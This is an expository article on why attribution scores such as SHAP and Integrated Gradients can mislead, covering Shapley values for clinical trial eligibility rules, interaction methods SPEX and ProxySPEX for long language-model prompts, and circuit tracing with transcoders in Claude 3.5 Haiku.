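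Another impossibility result concerns recourse, the task of telling people what to change to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based explanations that provide recourse cannot be robust*, studied scores that vary continuously with the input. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such scores can fail near the decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone whose x is below −1 or above 1. An applicant at 0.1 should raise x, and one at −0.1 should lower it. A score that gives both the right direction must be positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets a score of zero, even though moving x far enough in either direction would bring approval.

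### Experiments on trained networks

The proof uses models built for the purpose, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* bacteria and the age of abalone, a type of sea snail. Three were sets of images, showing handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and scored 20 test examples on each network.

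To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of an example and moved one feature in steps across a window of 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the correct answer was whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its actual value than when it was below. For the other task, finding spurious features, it was whether moving the feature made the output vary more than moving 80% of the other features did. They then checked how well the scores predicted these answers at 40 cut-off points.

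SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were often simple enough for a slope to describe them well. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum value.

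The tests concern small changes, so they may unfairly favor LIME and the gradient, which describe the model only near the input, over SHAP. However, the results were similar for windows from 1% to 50% of the feature's range, so SHAP's failure isn't confined to tiny changes. The image experiments are harder to apply in practice because they scored single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions.

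### Rules that are either on or off

The theorem doesn't directly cover the case that Bilodeau and colleagues use to motivate it. It assumes continuous features, though they say the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. Trial Pathfinder's scores compare cohorts with and without a rule, so each rule has only two values. The construction with P and Q can't be used here because it makes the models differ at values outside the tested range, and a two-valued rule has no such values. If an on-or-off feature doesn't interact with any other, a complete and linear method gives it a score exactly equal to the effect of switching it on.

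When rules interact, a score of zero still doesn't show that a rule has no effect. Let v be the change in the hazard ratio, in tenths, from a trial with no rules. The table gives invented figures for two trials with two rules each.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| v with no rules | 0 | 0 |
| v with rule 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| v with rule 2 only | 2 | 1 |
| v with both rules | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of rule 1 | 0 | 0 |
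| Shapley value of rule 2 | 1 | 1 |

In trial B, rule 1 has no effect. In trial A, it adds 1 when it is added first and subtracts 1 when it is added after rule 2, so its average effect is 0. Suppose trial A's hazard ratio is 0.80 with no rules and 0.90 with both. If a designer drops rule 1 because it scored zero, the hazard ratio rises to 1.00 and the drug no longer appears to prolong life.

The two trials have the same scores for both rules, so the argument from the theorem applies again. Nobody who sees only the scores can tell whether dropping rule 1 matters. More generally, for any scores s₁ and s₂ and any number d, there is a v that equals 2s₁ − d with rule 1 only, s₁ + s₂ − d with rule 2 only, and s₁ + s₂ with both. Its Shapley values are s₁ and s₂, and the effect of adding rule 1 to rule 2 is d. Trial A has d = −1 and trial B has d = 0. Without some restriction on v, Shapley values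 therefore don't determine what happens when a designer drops a particular rule from a particular trial.

Under some restrictions, a score of zero does show that a rule has no effect. If rules never interact, a rule's score equals its effect. If adding a rule never lowers the hazard ratio in any combination, its contributions cannot cancel, so a score of zero means they are all zero. Even then, a score close to zero is weaker evidence. With p rules, the effect of adding a rule last has a weight of 1/p in the average, so with ten rules a score of 0.01 is compatible with a change of 0.10 when the designer drops that rule from the full set.

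The inference is also safe if the hazard ratio hardly changes under any combination of rules, since every contribution must then be small. This may be true of lung cancer trials. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation of many combinations of criteria in advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, which found that hazard ratios varied little. It suggests that trial results look better than results in ordinary care partly because doctors recruit patients with a better prognosis, regardless of the formal rules. If so, Liu and colleagues may well have been right about the rules they scored near zero, but they would be right because the hazard ratio varies little across combinations, which a designer can't learn from the scores.

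Their result for the relaxed rules is also stronger evidence than any single score, because it compares the hazard ratio under two complete sets of rules. It supports relaxing those rules together, but it doesn't show that each could be dropped on its own, since the effects of two relaxed rules might cancel out. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a later review, cites Trial Pathfinder as a way to relax criteria "without sacrificing patient safety or statistical robustness". Designers who rely on this should check the exact set of rules they plan to use.

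### Querying the model directly

As a general rule, Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend checking the planned change. They advise people to state their question precisely and then run the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. For a trial, finding out what happens without rule 1 takes two hazard ratios, one with the rule and one without. Testing the removal of each of ten rules in turn takes 11 estimates, whereas exact Shapley values require all 1,024 combinations. Each estimate has some sampling error, so a small difference between two of them could be noise.

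Continuous features need more queries because an effect may appear only in part of the range. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to δ can raise the output by ε or more, or never raises it at all. The proposed test runs the model at n random points in the range and reports an effect if the output is higher at any of them. When there is no effect, the test never reports one, so its specificity is 1. When there is an effect, the output must be raised at every point less than ε/L from the peak, and the paper gives

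sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The paper's example uses L = 1, a 5% change in the feature (δ = 0.05) and a 1% rise in the output (ε = 0.01). Each random point then has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five points give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, the chance per query drops to 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90%, but by their formula, 20,000 queries give 88%, and 90% takes about 22,000.

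The formula is also too optimistic when the peak lies at the end of the range, as it does if the output rises steadily. Half of the revealing stretch then falls outside the range, and the chance per query is only 20%. One feature then needs 11 random points for 90% sensitivity, and ten features need about 22 million if the peak is in a corner. Evenly spaced points solve this problem. If we divide the range into three equal parts and query the middle of each, some point always lies within 0.0083 of the peak, where the output is raised by at least 0.0016. For ten features, the same grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points and never misses an effect of the assumed size.

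These numbers depend on knowing L, the limit on how fast the output can change. For a large network, a guaranteed value of L may be so high that the number of queries becomes impractical. Brute force therefore suits narrow questions about a few features.

### Irrelevant features with nonzero scores

Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to define explanations, raise a different objection, which is that SHAP can give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one. They call a set of feature values sufficient if fixing those values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any value were removed.

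A relevant feature can score 0 while an irrelevant one does not. Suppose a model has two binary features, a and b, and outputs 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, it outputs 4 if b = 0 and 0 if b = 1. At the input a = b = 1, the value of a guarantees the output of 1 whatever b is, so a is relevant and b is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 1.5. It becomes 1 if we know only that a = 1, and 0.5 if we know only that b = 1. Adding a therefore changes the expected output by −0.5 if it comes first and by +0.5 if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. Adding b changes it by −1 or 0, so b scores −0.5 and ranks above a by size despite being irrelevant.

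The cancellation is the same as for rule 1 in trial A. A defender of the scores can reply that they correctly describe the average output, since learning that b = 1 lowers the expected value when a is unknown. But a user who wants to know why the model gave this prediction has to disregard the score of zero to find the feature that guarantees it.

Averaging the outputs causes part of the problem. If 0, 1 and 4 are names of categories, their average has no meaning. A simple fix is to score 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. The scores then become ½ for a and 0 for b, as they should.

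This repair doesn't always give irrelevant features a zero. Suppose the model outputs 1 for every input except a = 0, b = 1, where it outputs 0. At a = b = 1, the value of a still guarantees the prediction and b is irrelevant. The scores are 3/8 for a and −1/8 for b. The ranking is right, but b gets a nonzero score because setting b to 1 makes a different prediction possible when a is unknown.

Logical relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that matters only in one very unlikely combination from one that matters almost everywhere. Checking guarantees over all possible inputs can also take a lot of computation, although the algorithms have improved.

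### Proposed repairs and the case for Shapley scores

One way to avoid the theorem is to stop comparing the input with a distant baseline. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but changes v. Missing features vary randomly around their actual values, and v(S) is the variance of the output that remains when the features in S stay fixed. A feature is important if fixing it removes much of this variance. The scores sum to minus the total local variance rather than to a difference between outputs, so the method isn't complete in the theorem's sense. Gajewski and colleagues report that it outperforms KernelSHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

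This method gives the feature a nonzero score for both models P and Q, correctly showing that the output is sensitive to it. However, x and −x vary equally, so with small variations the two scores are practically the same, and the user still can't tell whether to raise or lower the feature. The method therefore helps with finding spurious features but not with recourse. It also has no obvious use for eligibility rules, because nobody can vary an on-or-off rule by a small amount.

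Taimeskhanov and Garreau take the theorem as a warning that, under very general assumptions, even a large positive score doesn't establish that a feature matters. One of their alternative scores, the average output with a feature held at its actual value, doesn't solve the problem of the two trials. The average of v is 1 in trial A and ½ in trial B, with or without rule 1 in force, so rule 1 again appears to have no effect in either trial.

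Critics also disagree about which features should score zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model correct for something else. The breakfast column in the blood glucose example was a suppressor variable, so by that standard it should score zero. But if the model uses the column, zero would be the wrong answer to Bilodeau and colleagues' question, so no single score can meet both standards.

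The best defence of Shapley values is that they are meant to divide credit, not to predict what a particular change would do. Some recent work uses them in this way. In 2026, van de Wiel and colleagues divided the accuracy of their cancer model between genes and tumour stage, and Gnasso treated the scores as statistical quantities with confidence intervals. Neither use requires a zero to mean that the feature has no effect. An average over all combinations of rules can also help a designer who doesn't yet know which other rules a trial will have. But the defence doesn't apply to the sentence that Bilodeau and colleagues quoted, because that sentence makes a claim about a rule's effect.

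For eligibility rules, the analyst can fix this problem without a new method by reporting the smallest and largest contributions next to the score. An exact calculation of a Shapley value already includes every contribution that goes into the average. For rule 1, the smallest and largest contributions are −1 and 1 in trial A, and both are 0 in trial B.

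## Long prompts: inputs that matter only in combination

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of scoring words individually with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which is praise even though "never" and "fails" are negative words. Hiding "never" changes a sentiment classifier's rating from positive to negative. LIME and SHAP give both words positive scores, but these scores don't show that each word's effect depends on the other.

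Two models can have the same importance scores but respond differently when their inputs change. Suppose inputs a and b are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a missing input takes a random value. One model computes ab and another computes (a + b)/2. At a = b = 1 both output 1, and both have an average output of 0, so each model's scores must sum to 1. In the model ab, knowing one input leaves the expected output at 0, and adding the other raises it to 1. In the model (a + b)/2, each input adds ½ whether it comes first or second. Averaging over the two orders gives both models the scores (½, ½). If we flip both inputs to −1, the first model still outputs 1, but the second outputs −1.

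### Scores for pairs and larger groups

An interaction score for a pair measures what two inputs add together beyond what each adds alone:

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S).

With no other inputs, S is empty. The model ab gets 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and (a + b)/2 gets 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0, so the pair score tells the two models apart. When there are other inputs, Δ can vary with S, and the Shapley interaction index takes an average:

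φ(a, b) = Σ w(S) · Δ(S), with w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)!,

where the sum runs over every group S that contains neither a nor b. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) interprets a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative index can mean either that two features are redundant or that one switches the other off. If either a or b is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, then Δ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If a raises the output to 1 and b cancels that effect, then Δ = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. Deleting b from the full input changes nothing if the two are redundant, but raises the output from 0 to 1 if b is a switch.

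A score for a group of k inputs combines 2ᵏ outputs with alternating signs, as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains. An explanation that stops at pairs also needs a rule for assigning larger joint effects to pairs and single inputs. Suppose the output is 1 if a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair ⅓ and each single input 0. Faith-Shap gives each pair ½ and each single input −1/6. Both sets of scores sum to 1, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) counts both methods among the three main indices. A pair score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which index produced it.

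Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, score pairs of inputs by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The second pass divides each input's score from the first pass among all the inputs. For the model 2a + 3b + 4ab at a = b = 1, with a baseline of zero, the first pass gives a a score of 4 and b a score of 5. The second pass splits the 4 into 3 for a itself and 1 for its pairing with b, and the 5 into 4 for b itself and 1 for its pairing with a. The pairing gets only 2 in total, although the joint term contributes 4, because the second pass assigns half of that term to the individual inputs.

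They repeated the procedure a third time for groups of three. On a made-up function of eight inputs, the method recovered the interactions they had built in. Their only real data were 416 records of house prices in Taipei, and they compared explanations for three of the houses. The method also needs the model's gradients, which outside users of a commercial language model usually don't have.

### Möbius and Fourier expansions

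We can avoid choosing an index by writing v as a sum with one term for every group of inputs. The Möbius expansion is

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over every group T inside S.

For 2a + 3b + 4ab, the Möbius terms are 2 for a, 3 for b and 4 for the pair. The Shapley value splits each term equally among its inputs, and the interaction indices combine the terms in other ways. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to n inputs, equal the Möbius terms when n is the total number of inputs.

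The Fourier expansion uses every group T, whether or not it lies inside S:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), with F(T) = 2⁻ᵖ · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S).

The sign depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of T's members. In the example, the constant term is 3.5, which is the average output over the four versions of the input. The terms for a and b are −2 and −2.5, and the term for the pair is 1. When both inputs are present, the terms for a and b change sign and the pair term does not, so the output is 3.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 1 = 9. Multiplying the term for a by −2 gives 4, the average effect of adding a when every group of other inputs counts equally. This average is the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value.

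Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion because it is less sensitive to noise than the Möbius expansion. A Möbius term for ten inputs is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent random error, the term's typical error is 32 times as large as a single output's. A Fourier term is an average of outputs, which makes the error smaller.

The squares of the Fourier terms, excluding the constant, also sum to the variance of the output over all versions of the input. In the example, the variance is 4 + 6.25 + 1 = 11.25. The pair term accounts for 1/11.25, or about 9%, of it.

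Finding the large terms is the hard part. A prompt with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. Kang and colleagues say earlier interaction methods are practical only up to about 20 inputs.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that the Fourier expansion is sparse, meaning that nearly all its terms are close to zero, and low-degree, meaning that each large term involves only a few inputs.

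The program replaces some of the words with a placeholder for an unknown word and runs the model on the masked text. For a classifier, v(S) is the model's raw score for the positive class when only the words in S are visible. For question answering, v(S) measures how likely the model is to give its original answer after reading the masked text.

In its most thorough setting, SPEX first uses 256 specially structured masks. Applying the Fourier formula to the model's outputs under these masks gives 256 sums, and each term of the full expansion falls into one of these sums at random. If 100 terms are large, about two thirds of them are the only large term in their sum.

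To identify such a term, the program repeats the 256 masks with a chosen set of inputs switched from hidden to visible or from visible to hidden. The term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched inputs, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even. Ten repetitions are enough to identify one input among 1,000, and SPEX uses about 50 to identify groups of up to five.

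The small terms in the same sum can make some of the answers wrong. SPEX therefore takes its questions from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code developed for digital communication. With basic decoding, SPEX always identifies the large term if the number of inputs in the term plus the number of wrong answers is at most five. It then subtracts that term from the other sums, which may leave another large term on its own, and continues until it finds no more.

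SPEX does this with three random groupings. For 467 to 973 inputs, each grouping uses 256 original masks and 50 switched versions of each, for a total of 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model runs. The result is a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask.

### Faithfulness on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested these formulas by how well they predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. Their measure of faithfulness is

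R² = 1 − Σ (v̂ − v)² / Σ (v − v̄)²,

where v̂ is the prediction and v̄ the average output. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The film reviews went to DistilBERT, a small classifier. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic on a passage, went to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

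| Task | Inputs | Model runs per text | SPEX | Best single-score method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

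The perfect result in the first row is unsurprising. A text of up to 14 words has fewer possible masks than the number of model runs available to SPEX, so one could try them all. The longer texts are the real test. SPEX's advantage on them depends on the task, and is only 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words.

The best single-score method was always LIME or the Banzhaf value. SHAP did far worse, with an R² of −6.77 on reviews of 256 to 511 words. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because its scores are meant to sum to the output for the full text, not to predict the output when many words are missing.

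Random masks also produce texts unlike the prompts people write. Nearly all of these masks hide between 450 and 550 words of a 1,000-word text. A formula that predicts the output well for such texts can still be wrong about what happens when a user changes two words.

Kang and colleagues ran two other tests. On the longer texts, hiding the inputs that SPEX ranked highest changed the output more than hiding those chosen by single-score methods. They also compared the interactions SPEX found with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering the HotpotQA questions. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences, out of 341,376 possible groups. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, but the annotations show which sentences a reader needs, which may differ from the ones the model used.

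### A trolley puzzle with an easy answer

The clearest example of an interaction comes from a modified trolley problem given to GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. In the usual problem, pulling a lever saves five people but kills someone else. In the modified version, the trolley is already heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain the reader's muscles. The model had to say whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time, but the right answer is "true".

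SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that these words recall the original problem and that the model may have overfitted to it.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check on this explanation. Replacing only "trolley" with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because the changed prompts were still readable and the model's answer changed.

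The check shows that "trolley" alone didn't cause the error, but it doesn't establish an interaction among four words. Replacing "lever" alone might have had the same effect. Ruling this out would require testing all 16 combinations of original and replaced words.

The interaction also doesn't carry over to every model. Llama solved the same puzzle only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX found different interactions for it, including one among the words "you haven't yet" in the final sentence about stretching. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it contains a reason not to pull the lever.

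### ProxySPEX and the use of hierarchy

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per explanation takes too much computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes a method that needs less computation. It adds a third assumption, hierarchy, which means that when a group of inputs has a large Fourier term, the smaller groups inside it tend to have large terms too.

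Researchers measured hierarchy by listing the largest terms, removing one input at a time from each group, and calculating how often the smaller group was also on the list. The average was above 80% in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images.

The hierarchy can hold even when words matter only in combination. Suppose the output is 1 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. The four Fourier terms are ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, so the hierarchy is perfect. The single-word terms are large because half of all masks leave b visible, and adding a then changes the output.

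ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked prompts and trains a stand-in model, made of boosted decision trees, to predict the outputs. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they add one input at a time.

The program can then compute the Fourier terms directly from the trees. At each split, it averages the expansions of the two branches and assigns half of their difference to the groups that include the split input. For example, suppose a tree for 2a + 3b + 4ab splits on a and then on b. Without a, the outputs are 0 and 3, which gives a constant of 1.5 and a b term of −1.5. With a, the outputs are 2 and 9, which gives a constant of 5.5 and a b term of −3.5. Averaging the branches gives a constant of 3.5 and a b term of −2.5. Half the differences give an a term of −2 and an ab term of 1, so all four terms match the earlier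 calculation.

A tree of depth d can have up to about 4ᵈ Fourier terms, but Butler and colleagues found that keeping the largest 200 or so preserved nearly all the faithfulness. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) skips the Fourier terms and calculates the chosen interaction index directly from the trees, so it doesn't have to discard any terms at this stage.

The number of model runs was α · p · log₂ p, with α between 2 and 8, which is 768 to 3,072 runs for 64 sentences and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Total time fell only by a factor of three to five because fitting the trees also takes time.

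Across four tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, which gives one score per input. Hiding the inputs it picked also changed the output more. The two question-answering tasks used Llama models, but the paper's main text gives their size as 8 billion parameters and the appendix as 3 billion.

The inputs can also be parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues scored 96 attention heads, components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They measured accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random selections of heads switched off, which took about two and a half hours. They then used the scores to choose which heads to remove. On questions kept aside for testing, the reduced models did better than those pruned with Lasso scores. This result is useful because it tests an actual change to the model.

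### Where the search fails

Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail when there is no sparse structure. If an output depended equally on all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs, any 200 of them would explain only 0.04% of its variance. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX found about 100 terms and left 24% of the variance unexplained. The faithfulness score doesn't show whether the remaining variance comes from thousands of small interactions or a few large ones that the search missed.

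A formula can also score high while omitting an interaction. For the model 2a + 3b + 4ab, a formula with no ab term still has an R² of 0.91.

ProxySPEX is also weak when large groups of inputs have strong terms but their subgroups do not. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller terms, and the boosted trees performed poorly on it. The researchers measured hierarchy on only 40 examples from two tasks, so hierarchy may be weaker elsewhere.

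Masking a word in the middle of a sentence with a placeholder also damages the grammar, so some of the interactions could reflect the model's response to that damage rather than to the missing word. Neither the SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper compares different placeholders or measures how much the scores depend on them. The trolley check avoided this problem by using synonyms, but someone has to choose them by hand, and they may carry part of the effect under study.

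Even a correct explanation may be too long to read. Two hundred terms are few compared with 166 million triples, but a person would still have to work out what the words in each group have in common and how the groups overlap. Both papers acknowledge that interactions are hard to interpret and call for better ways to display them.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, consider this a serious weakness. They grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, from basic faithfulness to experiments that confirm a new prediction. They rate SPEX "partial" on three levels and "unaddressed" on the other two, shared understanding among users and confirmed predictions. They object that the HotpotQA annotations are a flat list, which can't confirm that particular items work together. They also note that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of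 datasets. Yu is also a co-author of SPEX.

Yu also helped develop iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions in biological data. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested. SPEX has no comparable confirmation yet. In the trolley check, a change based on an interaction corrected the model's answers, but only for one puzzle.

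## A two-step factual answer: tracing steps inside a language model

Scores for words and groups of words come from changing a prompt and recording the output, so they can't show the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in training.

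Suppose one model takes both steps and another uses a stored list that pairs Dallas directly with Austin, but they give the same output for every masked version of the prompt. Then v(S) is the same for both models, and so are all the Shapley values, interaction indices and Fourier terms computed from it. Telling the models apart requires looking at their internal computation.

### Patching one component at a time

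Claude is a transformer, like most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn updates these lists. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit.

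Activation patching tests a component by replacing its value with one from another run. To look for a Texas step, a researcher could run the model on the Dallas sentence and on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, then repeat the Dallas run with one component's value copied from the Oakland run. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, that component carries information that differs between the two sentences.

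Each component needs a separate run, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give this as the motivation for attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the component's value in the Dallas run, a′ is its value in the Oakland run, and m is a measure of the answer, such as the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. Like the gradient, these estimates can miss a component's effect where m is locally flat.

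Both methods can find components that affect the output without showing what those components represent. Examining individual neurons doesn't solve this, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

### A more readable copy of the model

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked on this problem in 2024 with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider layer that imitates an MLP but has only a few units active at a time. Researchers call these units features, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

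a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ.

The first line computes the activity a of each feature in layer ℓ from x, the token's list of numbers at that point. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line adds up what the active features write, and the result ŷ should match the real MLP output y. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ),

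where the second sum penalises active features and λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. To label a feature, people read the texts that activate it most strongly.

The imitation is imperfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore record the difference y − ŷ at every layer and token and add it back as an error term. With these terms, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match is guaranteed only for that prompt, because the error terms change with the input.

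### From direct effects to a graph

Attention is the other obstacle. What a head brings to the last token is a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens, and the weights themselves depend on the text in a nonlinear way. Ameisen and colleagues keep the weights at the values they had in the original run, and do the same with the divisors that the model uses to rescale its numbers. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

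A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

Here a_s is the source feature's activity, and w is the sum over all routes from s to t that pass through no other feature. Each product a_s w is the weight of an edge in an attribution graph. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold is applied, so a version of completeness holds at each node.

The following invented graph is a much reduced version of the Dallas case. Each row shows where a node's input comes from.

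| Receiving node | Dallas | capital | Texas | say a capital | Error terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 4 |
| say a capital | 0 | 2 | – | – | 0 | 2 |
| Austin (logit) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

Dallas supplies 12.5% of Austin's input directly. It also supplies three quarters of the input to Texas, which supplies half of Austin's, so another 37.5% arrives through Texas. Its total influence is 50%. The influence of "capital" is 25%, and the error terms account for the remaining 25%. For a full graph, the same calculation over paths of every length is

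B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where N holds each node's incoming edges as shares of their total, ignoring signs.

Two scores measure how much of such a graph the error terms leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the inputs, which is 75% here if Dallas and "capital" count as the inputs. The completeness score, which is separate from the completeness axiom, gives partial credit for the share of each important node's input that does not come from error terms. It is 86% in this example.

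Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups called supernodes. One Texas feature in the Haiku graph, for example, responds to law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part matters for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours.

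### Swapping Texas for California

In the Haiku graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated others that promote saying the name of a capital, and both branches promoted "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph had direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

To check this, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups, then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some required stronger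 activation.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The interventions overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. Because attention also stays fixed, a direct effect in the graph, such as that of Dallas on Texas, is almost certain to appear in the test. The main evidence therefore comes from effects further along, and Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's actual answer, such as the change to Sacramento. A model that relied only on the link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to answer Sacramento when the intervention replaces Texas with California.

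The swap doesn't measure how much the Texas step normally contributes. To change the answer, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activity. In the invented graph, setting Texas to 0 lowers Austin's logit by 2, which is what Texas contributed, while setting it to −4 lowers the logit by 4. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically tried several end layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

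### The copy and the original

Without error terms, the copy is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, and the copy chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar replacement of all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. Sample images for 10 prompts kept the original's general composition and object placement but differed in textures and other fine details.

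Even a perfect match in outputs wouldn't show that the copy works the same way. Suppose the original's first MLP turns Dallas into Texas and its second turns Texas into Austin. A single cross-layer feature for Dallas could write "Texas" into the first MLP's output and "Austin" into the second's. The reconstruction error would be zero, but the graph would show Austin coming straight from Dallas. The penalty on active features can favour this version, because it uses one feature instead of two. Some of the shortcut in the Haiku graph could therefore be an artefact of the copy.

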